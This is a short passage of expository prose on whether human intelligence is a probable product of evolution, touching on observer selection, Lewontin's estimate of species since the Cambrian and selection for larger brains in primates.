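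Human intelligence is a particularly poor guide to what evolution tends to produce. Lewontin conservatively guessed that about two billion species had appeared since the Cambrian began, and only the human lineage has developed writing or science. We cannot tell from a single case whether this was a likely outcome that takes a long time or a very unlikely one that happened once. Its appearance on Earth adds little evidence, because only a species with something like human intelligence could ask the question.

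Selection probably favoured intelligence among our ancestors, since the trend towards it in primates is strong and an organ that uses as much energy as the brain is unlikely to have grown so much by drift. But this concerns one branch of the tree of life under particular conditions, so it does not make intelligence part of the target for life on Earth. The colleague's own target, a stable set of living things, might not include any intelligent species.
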